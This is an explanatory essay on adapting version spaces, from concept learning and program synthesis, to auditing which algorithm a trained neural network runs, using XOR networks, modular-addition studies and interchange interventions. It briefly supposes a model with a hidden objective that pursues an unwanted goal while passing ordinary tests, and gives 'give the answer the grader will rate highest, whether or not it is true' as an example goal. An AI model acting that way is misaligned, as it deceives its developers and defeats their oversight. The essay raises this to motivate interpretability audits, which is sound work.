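# Version spaces as a method for auditing which algorithm a neural network runs

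## Version spaces and the question of which algorithm a network runs

A version space is the set of all hypotheses in a chosen language that agree with the evidence so far. The idea comes from concept learning, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can infer general rules from examples. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, discussed it in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell's method keeps every rule that the data have not yet contradicted, so it never has to backtrack as a learner that commits to a single rule must when a new example contradicts that rule.

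The same method can be applied to the newer question of which algorithm a trained neural network runs. The hypotheses are candidate algorithms, each describing the steps by which the network might turn inputs into outputs. The auditor gathers evidence by running the network and examining its internals, and removes any candidate that a result contradicts. The remaining candidates are called survivors.

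### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a calculation done in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers the neurons produce, called activations, change with the network's input.

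Some networks are small enough to write out in full. Network P takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and has two neurons in its middle layer:

- h1 = max(0, a + b)
- h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)
- output = h1 − 2 × h2

On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. This function is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two input bits is 1.

A person can pick those weights by hand, but in a large network an automatic procedure adjusts billions of weights over a vast number of examples to improve the outputs. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Anthropic, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes models as learning their own strategies, which their developers cannot read. Such a model's code contains the arithmetic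 of the layers and its weight file contains numbers, so if there is an algorithm that a person could follow, nobody has written it down in either place.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms networks run, often start by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. OpenAI describes one in a model trained on Python code, where a string that opens with a single quote must close with one, and likewise for double quotes. Two neurons in an early layer produce one signal for the presence of any quote and another for its type. Later, an attention operation, which moves information between positions in the text, finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. When the researchers removed the rest of the model, this small circuit still did the task,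 and when they deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed. However, they had trained the model with most of its weights forced to zero to make such circuits easy to find, and ordinary networks are far more tangled.

### Keeping every rule that fits

Let H be the hypothesis language: the full collection of rules that the investigator is prepared to consider. The version space is then

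VS = {h in H : h agrees with every observation}.

The obvious way to compute the version space is to list every rule in H and cross out those that each observation contradicts. *Concept Learning*, a set of university notes, calls this *List-Then-Eliminate*. It works when H is small.

Suppose a black box takes three binary inputs, x1, x2 and x3, and returns yes or no according to a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. For each input, the rule can require a 1, require a 0, or ignore it, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. Including the rule that always returns no brings the total to 28.

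The box returns yes on 111. That removes "always no" and every rule that requires a 0 somewhere, leaving 8 rules. It returns no on 011. The 8 rules can only require 1s, so the ones that return no on 011 are the 4 that require x1. The box returns yes on 110, so the rule cannot require x3, which leaves "x1" and "x1 AND x2". These two disagree on 101, which makes 101 a distinguishing input: a yes leaves only "x1", and a no leaves only "x1 AND x2". Testing 010 instead would not separate them, since both return no there.

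Listing every rule soon becomes impractical, since twenty inputs already allow about 3.5 billion conjunctions. Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm avoids this by ordering rules by generality, where one rule is more general than another if it returns yes everywhere the other does. The algorithm stores only the specific boundary S, which holds the most specific rules that fit the data, and the general boundary G, which holds the most general ones. These boundaries are enough because a rule belongs to the version space exactly when it is more general than some member of S and more specific than some member of G (each rule counts as both relative to itself). The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, states this proposition.

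A positive example pushes S upwards. The algorithm replaces any member of S that returns no with its smallest generalisations that return yes, and drops any member of G that returns no. A negative example pushes G downwards in the mirror-image way. On the black box the run looks like this:

| Observation | Rules left | Specific boundary S | General boundary G |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 28 | always no | always yes |
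| 111: yes | 8 | x1 AND x2 AND x3 | always yes |
| 011: no | 4 | x1 AND x2 AND x3 | x1 |
| 110: yes | 2 | x1 AND x2 | x1 |

A boundary can contain more than one rule. If the negative example had been 001, G would have contained both "x1" and "x2". Mitchell generalised the approach in his 1982 article *Generalization as Search*, which treats learning as a search through this ordering.

Three observations and one query were enough here only because H was so narrow. There are 256 possible yes/no functions of three binary inputs, and if H contained all of them, the same three observations would leave 32. For each of the five untried inputs, 16 of these functions would return yes and 16 no, so the version space would give no basis for a prediction. The Foundations of Computational Agents chapter calls the restriction to conjunctions a language bias, and points out that generalisation is impossible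 without some bias. However, the restricted language may not include the correct rule. If the box had returned yes on 010 after the first two observations, no rules would have remained, since all four survivors require x1. An empty version space means that either the language lacks the correct rule or an observation is wrong, but we can't tell which from the empty space alone. A single faulty observation can also remove the correct rule while leaving wrong ones, and the error would then go unnoticed.

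### One function, several algorithms

So far the hypotheses have been functions, pairings of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the one to the other, and a single function can have many. XOR is the standard small case. One way to compute it is

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b),

which can go by the name *not-both*. Another is

(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b),

or *only-one*. The two work out different things along the way, and still their outputs agree on every input:

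| Input | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who tried all four inputs would know the function completely and would still have both algorithms in the version space. Network P looks like *not-both*: its neuron h1 is above zero exactly when a OR b holds, and h2 is above zero exactly when a AND b holds. Now take a network Q with the same layout but other weights, where h1 = max(0, a − b), h2 = max(0, b − a), and the output is h1 + h2. It also computes XOR, and its two neurons are the two halves of *only-one*. (One could just as fairly describe P as counting the ones and then correcting for a count of two. Already there is a third candidate.)

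The best-known claimed case of trained networks differing in this way is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and argued that networks trained on the same sums had learned different algorithms. In the Clock algorithm, each number is an angle on a circle and the network adds the angles. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle, and the slice containing the midpoint gives the answer. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are farther apart on the circle, so the network's score for the correct answer should depend on the difference between the inputs under Pizza but not under Clock. The researchers measured the share of variation in that score that remains when the difference is held fixed, and found 0.17 for a network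 with constant attention and 0.85 for a standard one.

A good fit is weak evidence in a case like this. After Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in the network they classed as Pizza, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. An auditor who had considered only Clock might have taken that as support for it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap on synthetic data, where the mathematical description suited to each algorithm captures 0.81 of the variance produced by the other.

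The two-algorithm reading is in dispute. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, treating all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within such a group, and the points formed the same disc. They conclude that both architectures run the same algorithm. Whether the gap between 0.17 and 0.85 marks a second algorithm or a variant of the first depends on what counts as the same algorithm. The field has not settled that question, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic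 Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. A version space needs a convention of this kind, at least to decide whether two entries on its list are the same algorithm.

### Three kinds of evidence

Outputs are the cheapest evidence, and they can remove a candidate only by showing that it computes the wrong function.

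Activations can narrow the candidates further. In network P, the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same middle-layer activations, 1 and 0, so nothing computed after that layer can depend on which bit was 1. The intermediate steps of *only-one* depend on this, so the activations rule it out for P. In network Q, the inputs 00 and 11 produce identical activations, which rules out *not-both*.

Trained networks are seldom this tidy, and their activations may contain information that the network does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses the distinction between information that an observer can decode and information that the network uses. It cites findings that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. An auditor who can decode "a AND b" from some layer therefore has a reason to keep *not-both*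 on the list of candidates, but not a good reason to remove its rivals.

To learn what the network uses, the auditor has to intervene by replacing an activation with a chosen value, running the rest of the calculation, and observing the output. If the auditor holds h2 at zero on input 11, network P's output changes from 0 to 2 because h2 no longer signals "both". Network Q's output stays the same, since h2 was already zero. An important type of intervention, the interchange intervention, takes the replacement value from the same network's run on another input.

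Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use interventions to explain what it means for a network to run an algorithm. There must be a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's states such that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. They also note that researchers are in a better position than brain scientists, because they can record and alter any part of an artificial network, limited only by the amount of computation required.

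Even with full access, the results can be hard to interpret. An intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues also point to work in which later parts of a network partly compensated after researchers disabled some attention heads (the units that carry out attention), so the measured effect included both the damage and the repair. Passing such tests also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a small XOR network in which two different algorithms both passed perfectly.

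### Why the algorithm matters when the tests agree

If two algorithms agree on every possible input, a user who cares only about outputs can ignore the difference between them. XOR has four possible inputs, so an auditor can check them all. A language model has far too many, so the auditor can confirm agreement only on the inputs that were tested. Two candidate algorithms that agree on all of those may still give different outputs on the rest.

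In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation. They trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to classify strings of up to forty parentheses, using training data on which two rules always gave the same answer. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses; the other also requires proper nesting. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But when tested on strings such as ")(", which balance in number but do not nest, some networks accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. Among networks with two or three layers, the random seed was one of the factors that influenced which rule emerged.

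A third cluster of networks followed neither rule and classified the new strings by the first symbol alone. This shortcut cannot have produced their accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and is suppressed on ordinary inputs but active on others. If an auditor's hypothesis language had included only counting and nesting, the version space for these networks would have become empty, but only after the auditor tested the unusual strings.

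An auditor could to some degree have told the networks apart beforehand by looking inside them. Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones. But when the researchers flattened the attention patterns, networks with one type of these heads got worse at nesting and those with another type got better, so the second type predicted the rule while working against it. The prediction also required comparing many sibling networks, which someone auditing a single model will not usually have. Research on language models offers some support for using causal evidence. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) proposes using the features that causally contribute to a model's answers on familiar inputs to predict whether it will be correct on new kinds of input. Li and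 colleagues report that these features predicted errors better than non-causal ones did.

Knowing which algorithm a model runs matters most if the model has a hidden objective, meaning it secretly pursues a goal its developers did not want, because such a model might pass every ordinary test.

### The order of an audit

No published audit of a large language model appears to have kept a complete version space. The parts of such an audit exist separately in concept learning, program synthesis and interpretability. An audit that combined them would work as follows.

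1. Write down the candidates. The auditor picks a hypothesis language and lists, or stores in some compact form, the algorithms it can express that might produce the behaviour. An algorithm outside the language cannot turn up later as a survivor.
2. Test them against the outputs, the activations and the results of interventions, and strike out those that fail. For candidates that describe the network only approximately, the auditor should fix beforehand how large a mismatch counts as failure.
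3. Choose the next experiment by asking where the survivors disagree. For the black box this was the input 101; for *not-both* and *only-one* no input will do, and the experiment has to be an intervention. Then return to testing, for as long as a useful experiment remains and the budget allows.
4. Interpret what remains. A lone survivor is the only candidate in the chosen language that fits, which is a weaker claim than that the network runs it. Where several survive, the auditor has to work out whether they would behave differently on any input that matters, and can report with some confidence whatever they all predict.

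## Writing down the candidate algorithms and storing them all

An audit starts with the choice of a hypothesis language, which determines which algorithms can be candidates, how many there are and whether a computer can check them. The language should also describe intermediate steps, because auditors can use activations and interventions to test a candidate only if it has steps to compare with the network's.

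### Five languages

Boolean formulas, built from AND, OR and NOT, are the simplest choice. They can express any yes/no function of a fixed number of bits, and their sub-formulas are intermediate steps, as "a OR b" is in *not-both*. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits (65,536 for four bits and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six), and each can be written as many different formulas. A computer can evaluate a formula on any input and check whether two formulas always agree, though the time this check takes may double with each extra bit. Formulas don't naturally handle inputs of different lengths, so they suit text poorly.

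A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. An automaton with 22 states can check proper nesting in the strings of up to forty parentheses that Li and colleagues used, with one state for each depth from 0 to 20 and one for rejection. No finite automaton can do this for strings of every length. With n states, k symbols and a fixed starting state, there are n^(kn) × 2^n automata. For two symbols, there are 64 automata with two states, 5,832 with three and 1,048,576 with four, though many differ only in how the states are numbered. A program can easily compare two automata by building a third that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree, then looking for a string that it accepts.

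Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, used a version of this comparison for temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. Formulas in this language translate into finite automata. Their program kept an explicit version space of up to 5.1 million formulas. When it compared its current guess with every rival, it identified all 36 target rules, using an average of fewer than seven queries beyond ten initial examples. However, the program was given the size of the target formula to within one symbol, and an auditor has no such information about a network. Its memory use also grew with the whole language, because it built long formulas from shorter ones and had to store the shorter ones even after the data had contradicted them.

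RASP is a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. One operation selects, for each position in a sequence, the positions it should attend to. Another averages the values found there, and the rest act on each position separately. In RASP, the counting rule for parentheses selects every position, averages a value that is 1 for an opening parenthesis and 0 for a closing one, and accepts if the result is one half. To check proper nesting, the program also computes an average at each position over that position and everything before it, and none of these averages may fall below one half. A RASP program is closer to how a transformer works than an automaton is, because a transformer processes all positions at once.

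The number of such programs grows quickly with their length. Suppose a RASP-like language has ten operations that each combine two earlier results, and every program starts from the symbols and their positions. There are then 40 programs of one line, 3,600 of two lines and about 52 billion of five. A computer can run any of them on a given input, but proving that two of them always agree may require trying every input up to some length. A language model's vocabulary is too large for that.

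A general-purpose language such as Python can express any procedure a computer can carry out. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, and constants can take any value. Some programs never stop, so the auditor has to set a time limit and decide what to do with candidates that exceed it. No method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same output for the same input.

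The last option is to state a goal in natural language, for instance "give the answer that the grader will rate highest, whether or not it is true". This is the most direct way to describe a hidden objective. But it leaves out the algorithm's steps, there is no defined number of such sentences, and a person or another model has to judge what output the goal implies in each case.

Roy and Huang's program accepts hints in natural language only after something else, such as a language model, translates them into formulas. They assumed the translation was correct and did not test it. In their example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another. The hint "every pickup must be followed by a delivery" is true of this rule but incomplete, since it allows two pickups in a row. Roy and Huang found that even false hints were harmless if the program used them only to decide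 which formulas to compare first. If it used them to exclude formulas, a false hint could exclude the right one. An auditor who suspects a particular goal could likewise test the matching candidates early without discarding the others.

| Language | What it can express | Growth in candidates | Mechanical consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas | any yes/no function of a fixed number of bits | 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, with many formulas for each | yes |
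| Finite automata | rules that need a fixed amount of memory | n^(kn) × 2^n for n states and k symbols | yes, and comparing two is easy |
| RASP-like programs | steps that resemble a transformer's operations | faster than exponential in the number of lines | yes, one input at a time |
| General code | any computable procedure | exponential in program length | only with a time limit |
| Goals in natural language | aims, including hidden ones, without the steps | undefined | no, somebody has to interpret them |

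### Too narrow and too rich

If the observations are correct, an empty version space shows that the language is too narrow. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) proposed a framework for extending an unsuitable language automatically.

A language can also be too narrow without the auditor noticing. Suppose a black box with three binary inputs returns yes whenever x1 OR x2 holds, while the auditor's language contains only conjunctions. The auditor tries 100, 000, 101 and 110, and the box returns yes, no, yes and yes. Only the conjunction "x1" fits all four results, but it is wrong on 010 and 011. An auditor who tests only inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree would stop here, because only one candidate remains.

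To catch this error, the auditor needs some tests chosen without regard to the surviving candidates. At the end of Roy and Huang's procedure, the program does this by fixing its final formula and testing it on new random examples. A formula that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 such tests, even if the correct rule is outside the language. But this applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and a formula that differs from the network on one input in a million would almost certainly pass.

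At the other extreme, a program in general code can store every tested input with its recorded output and return anything for the rest. Such programs can fit any finite set of observations, and together they make every possible prediction for an untested input. The network's own weights and arithmetic also form a program in general code, which passes every test without explaining how the network works. An auditor can tell that a language is too rich when new results keep removing candidates but the remaining candidates' predictions for the next input vary as much as before.

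Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, use a standard formula that shows how the size of the language affects the amount of evidence needed. With probability at least 1 − δ, every survivor has an error rate of at most ε if the number of random examples, m, satisfies

m > (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the language. Take twenty binary inputs, an error rate of 10% and a δ of 5%. For conjunctions, 250 examples are enough. For the language of all yes/no functions the formula asks for more than 7 million, although there are only about a million different inputs.

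The same researchers ran into the problem with SMARTedit, their program for automating repetitive text editing. A user performs the first few repetitions, and SMARTedit infers a program to do the rest. In the basic version, the user presses a button before and after each repetition. The researchers also tried a version without buttons, in which any past action might have been the start of the task. It was less useful, mainly because each new action could be the start of another program, so the version space never stopped growing.

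A common compromise is to order the language by size. Roy and Huang's program starts with the shortest formulas and adds longer ones in stages, even while short ones survive, so a short formula that happens to fit doesn't end the search. An auditor who added longer formulas only after the version space became empty would lose this protection.

### Building large version spaces out of small ones

Mitchell's two boundaries work for yes/no rules because such rules have an order of generality, but programs that output text or numbers don't come with that order. In *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration*, Lau, Domingos and Weld extended the method to such programs. They noted that version spaces had seen little practical use, mainly because noisy data were hard to handle and the boundaries were often inefficient. They instead built a large version space by combining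 small ones. A union contains every program in any of its parts. A join contains every combination of one program from each part.

In SMARTedit, the ways to specify a cursor position form a union that includes searching for a string and giving a row and column. The row-and-column option is a join of one version space for rows and another for columns. After one demonstration of deleting a comment from a web page, the candidates for the first step included "move to row 4 and column 21" and "move to after the string *sample*", a word that happened to precede the comment. A second demonstration ruled out both and kept the correct hypothesis, which was to search for the marker that opens a comment.

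The saving comes from joins. Suppose a program has three slots, with 100 options for each. A full list of the programs would have 1,000,000 entries, but a join stores only the 300 options. If new evidence rules out half the options in each slot, the computer deletes 150 options, which eliminates 875,000 programs without checking each one and leaves 125,000.

This only works if the slots are independent, meaning that options which fit the evidence separately also fit it in every combination. Lau and colleagues prove that the space needed to store an independent join, and the time needed to update it, are the sums of what its parts need, plus a constant. For a dependent join, they can rise to the products. They give the example of learning a rectangle from points inside and outside it. The horizontal and vertical ranges can have separate version spaces if the sides must be parallel to the axes,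 but not if the rectangle may be tilted.

A designer can also treat a dependent join as independent, which lets in some impossible programs, such as one that pastes text without having cut any. This error is usually acceptable for an auditor, who can check and discard extra candidates later but cannot recover a correct one that is missing from the store.

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks, with one of the researchers giving the demonstrations. Nine tasks needed one demonstration and nine needed two before SMARTedit's most probable prediction was right on all the remaining repetitions. In one of those tasks, the user had to tell SMARTedit when to leave an inner loop. The slowest task took 19 demonstrations. Two hypotheses had agreed on the first 18 repetitions, and the wrong one had the higher probability. The 19th crossed the end of a row, where the two differed. If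 the user had demonstrated that case earlier, three demonstrations would have been enough.

These results show that a system with a well-chosen language can generalise from very little data. More than one program may still have remained, since SMARTedit weighted the survivors by how plausible its designers thought they were. The method was also fragile. Users' main complaint in a small study was that wrongly confirming one of SMARTedit's guesses could empty the version space, forcing them to start again.

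### Working backwards from an output

FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text transformation from a few examples, brought this approach to a mass market. *FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2015) describes a general form of the technique, in which the store is a graph with three types of node. A leaf node lists some programs directly, a union node merges the sets below it, and a join node applies one operator to every combination of arguments from the sets below it. Several nodes can point to the same set, so the store needs only one copy of it.

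A program that turns "323-708-7700" into "(323) 708-7700" might build the output by concatenating two pieces. The output has 14 characters, so there are 13 places to divide it, and choosing the first piece determines the second. Each piece then becomes a smaller problem of the same kind. The piece "708" could be a constant, or it could come from the input, where it is characters 5 to 7 and also the second run of digits. Polozov and Gulwani use the term "witness function" for a rule that works from a required output back to the arguments. With suitable witness functions, the computer builds programs that fit the example instead of generating millions of programs and testing them.

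Sharing keeps the result small. The output has 105 substrings, so if the language offered ten ways to produce each one, the store would need 1,050 expressions. Those expressions would represent about 345 trillion programs, because there are 8,192 ways to divide the output into pieces and ten choices for every piece.

When a second example arrives, the computer can build the set of programs that fit it and intersect that set with the first. To intersect a union with another set, it intersects each member with that set and merges the results. Two joins with different operators share no programs, and two joins with the same operator intersect argument by argument. If two three-slot joins share ten options in each slot, their intersection has 30 entries and represents 1,000 programs.

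Suppose the second example turns "510.220.5586" into "(510) 220-5586". This rules out the constant "708", but not "characters 5 to 7" or "the second run of digits", which both give "220". A third example that turns "(425)-706-7709" into "(425) 706-7709" rules out "characters 5 to 7", because those characters are now ")-7".

Intersecting two graphs can produce a graph with as many nodes as the product of their node counts. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by turning the surviving set of programs into a new, smaller language. The next search runs inside that language and has to consider only the newest example, because every program in it already fits the earlier ones.

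The sets can be very large. Polozov and Gulwani write of up to 10^30 programs that fit a given specification, and their graphs never exceeded 8,000 nodes in 139 data-extraction tests. Le and colleagues mention sets of up to 10^50 programs. Koppel, Guo and colleagues (2022) write in *Searching Entangled Program Spaces* that more than 10^100 programs may match a single FlashFill example. These numbers show excellent compression, but they also reflect how little one example reveals about the intended program. FlashFill ranks the matching programs and uses the best one. An auditor can also rank candidates, but ranking only expresses a preference and doesn't rule any of them out.

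In *Version Space Algebras are Acyclic Tree Automata*, Koppel (2021) proved that these graphs are a special case of tree automata, a much older structure. A tree automaton reads an expression from the innermost parts outwards. It gives each part a state that depends on the states of the parts inside it, and accepts the expression if the outermost part ends in an approved state. In Koppel's translation, each union node becomes a state and each join node becomes a rule for getting from the states of the arguments to the state of the result. The automaton accepts exactly the programs that the original graph represents, so methods developed for tree automata also work on version space algebras.

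Koppel credits Pollock and Haan with a matching result for e-graphs, which store expressions in groups whose members are known to be equal. An e-graph could shorten an auditor's list by merging "a OR b" with "b OR a", but the auditor would have to limit the merging rules. With all the laws of Boolean algebra, an e-graph could also merge *not-both* with *only-one*, since they compute the same function, and the auditor would lose the distinction the audit is meant to make.

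### Real-valued activations

Researchers developed these structures for data such as text, tables and program types. We can only infer how well they would work for networks. The compression requires parts that can vary independently, and working backwards requires operators with a manageable number of possible arguments for each output.

Polozov and Gulwani give examples of operators that fail the second requirement even on whole numbers. If the bitwise OR of two 32-bit numbers is all ones, there are 3^32 (almost two quadrillion) possible pairs of arguments. Inverting multiplication requires factoring, which is infeasible for large numbers. No general procedure exists for inverting polynomials with several whole-number unknowns.

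Neurons have the same problem. Network P from the previous section computes its output as h1 − 2 × h2. An output of 1 could come from h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, from h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.25, or from infinitely many other pairs. The function max(0, x) also returns 0 for every negative x. Rounding makes the number of possibilities finite but may leave it large. For example, if three values can each take 100 levels, there are 7,500 ways for them to add up to a total near the middle of the range. Polozov and Gulwani's method also groups programs that give the same value on an example, but exact matches are much rarer among real numbers than among short strings.

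An auditor has a big advantage over FlashFill because the auditor can record the network's activations, while FlashFill has only inputs and outputs and must work out what might have happened in between. If the auditor knows the alignment map, the rule that matches activations to the candidate's variables, they can test each step on its own recorded inputs and outputs without inverting anything. A candidate with three steps then gives three separate problems, and an independent join can store the answers. But if the auditor also has to search for the map, the choice of map and the choice of steps depend on each other.

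Allowing approximate agreement also makes the parts of a candidate depend on each other. Suppose a candidate adds up the results of three parts and may differ from the network by at most 0.2. If each part can be 0.1 too high, two such errors add up to 0.2, which is acceptable, but three add up to 0.3, which is not. Requiring each part to be within 0.06 would guarantee an acceptable total, but it would also reject combinations whose errors cancel out. Lau and colleagues suggest that for noisy data a learner could keep contradicted hypotheses and give them a small probability, but they left how to store such a version space efficiently to future work.

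*Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2026) handles programs with real-valued constants by enumerating abstract programs, each of which represents a set of concrete programs, and dividing those sets into smaller ones. An auditor could similarly treat all candidates with a threshold between 0 and 1 as one entry, and discard the entry if no threshold in that range fits. The paper's method searches for a single best program, so an audit would have to adapt it to keep every acceptable one.

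### Features that share neurons

Networks can store several features in the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when active. If only the first is active, a measurement along its direction gives 1. If the second is active too, the same measurement gives 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out, and the neurons have the same activations as when no feature is present.

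A hypothesis about the first feature therefore can't have a separate list of options, because the meaning of the measurement depends on the other two features. This is less of a problem if the features are rarely active together. On inputs where at most one is active, the auditor can read each feature unambiguously, so separate lists would work. They would fail on inputs where two or more are active, which may include some that the auditor cares about.

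Some dependences do less damage. Suppose each of three variables could be in any of 100 places, except that no two can share a place. Of the 1,000,000 combinations, 970,200 satisfy this restriction. An auditor could store the 300 options as if the variables were independent and reject the other 3% of combinations when they come up.

### Evidence that ties the parts together

Evidence about one part of a candidate leaves the compact store intact. Evidence about how several parts work together can break it, and the XOR networks are enough to show this. Take a language with three slots and two options for each:

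- h1 is "a OR b" or "a AND NOT b"
- h2 is "a AND b" or "NOT a AND b"
- the output is "h1 AND NOT h2" or "h1 OR h2"

This gives eight programs, of which only two, *not-both* and *only-one*, compute XOR. The auditor can rule out the other six by observing the outputs, but each of the six options appears in one of the two programs that remain. If the auditor stored the options in three separate lists, they could not delete any of them, and the lists would still represent all eight programs.

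An intervention can also rule out programs without removing an option from any list. Holding h2 at zero on input 11 makes no difference to network Q. This rules out two of the eight programs, but each option still appears in at least one of the other six, because the result depends on what h1 and h2 represent and on how the output combines them. By contrast, reading h1 in network P shows that it is above zero on input 11, which removes "a AND NOT b" from the list for h1 and leaves the other two lists unchanged.

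The storage needed depends on how many slots an experiment's result links. With three slots of 100 options each, a result that links two of them in an irregular way might leave 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs, so the store would need those pairs plus the 100 options for the third slot. If a result links all three and leaves an irregular half of the million programs, the store may need close to 500,000 entries. An auditor can keep the store smaller by measuring an intervention's effect on the next step of the calculation, which involves fewer parts than the final output.

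Koppel, Guo and colleagues address a restricted version of this problem. They observe that version space algebras, tree automata and e-graphs all rely on a program's parts being independent. Their structure adds equality constraints, which can require two parts of a program to be the same. In their tests, it solved 88% of program-synthesis problems, compared with 64% for an earlier system, and was eight times faster on average on the problems both solved. However, extracting a program from this compact structure is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. The structure also handles only equality, while an intervention can link parts in more complicated ways.

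A more flexible option is to store the evidence instead of a list of the surviving candidates. Roy and Huang built a second version of their program that writes the language and all the observations as one long logical formula. The formula's solutions are the candidates that fit, and a solver produces them on request. If the auditor can express a link between parts in logic, it can be added to the formula as another condition. The formula can take less memory than an explicit list when the language is large, but this version was slower in their tests, taking 22.4 seconds for the longest target rules compared with 8.8 for the list. The solver can find a survivor or prove that there is none, but counting the survivors is generally much harder. For a neural network, the auditor would also have to round the activations or use a solver that handles real-valued arithmetic.

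## Testing candidates against the network's insides

To test a candidate's intermediate steps, the auditor must first say where in the network each step is supposed to happen. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) set out the basic procedure, in which the auditor aligns the candidate's variables with parts of the network, makes matching interventions on both, and compares the results.

### One intervention on the XOR networks

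Suppose neuron h1 holds the first intermediate value in both candidates for XOR, *not-both* and *only-one*. That value is "a OR b" in *not-both* and "a AND NOT b" in *only-one*.

The auditor runs the network on a source input, 11, and records the activation at h1. They then run it on a base input, 00, but overwrite h1 with the recorded activation and let the rest of the calculation continue. This is an interchange intervention. Doing the same to each candidate on paper gives its prediction:

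| Candidate | Value copied from source 11 | Other value, from base 00 | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not-both* | a OR b = 1 | a AND b = 0 | 1 AND NOT 0 = 1 |
| *only-one* | a AND NOT b = 0 | NOT a AND b = 0 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |

Network Q outputs 0, which contradicts *not-both*. Network P outputs 2, because h1 is 2 on input 11 and h2 is 0 on input 00. That contradicts *only-one*. *Not-both* passes if the auditor counts any output above one half as a 1, but fails if the output has to be exactly 1. In that case, the surviving candidate is the one in which h1 counts the ones and h2 corrects for a count of two.

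Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarises many such tests. For a base input b, a source input s and a variable Z of the candidate,

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, Z from s) = A(b, Z from s)) / (number of pairs tested).

Here A(b, Z from s) is the candidate's output on b when Z takes the value it has on s, and N(b, Z from s) is the network's output after the matching replacement.

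XOR has 16 pairs of base and source inputs. If outputs above one half count as 1, *not-both* scores 16 out of 16 at h1 in network P, and the wrong candidate, *only-one*, scores 10 out of 16 (62.5%). *Only-one* gets those ten right because it makes the same predictions as *not-both* on them, and it gets the other six wrong. An auditor comparing candidates should therefore look separately at the pairs where their predictions differ.

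### Alignment maps

A failed test counts against the candidate and its alignment together. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with a tiny network that computes x1 AND x2:

- h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2
- the output is yes if h1 + h2 is above 1.8

Suppose that in the candidate algorithm, h1 carries x1, h2 carries x2, and the last step combines them with AND. The candidate then predicts that copying h1 from source 11 into base 01 will give yes. In the network, the copy changes h1 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network returns no and the candidate fails.

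However, the first layer only rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. If the auditor rotates the activations back, the two coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. Copying the first coordinate from the source and then reapplying the 20-degree rotation gives the activations for input 11, whose total is 1.88, and the network returns yes. The candidate passes every test under this alignment, but an auditor who looked only at single neurons would have deleted it.

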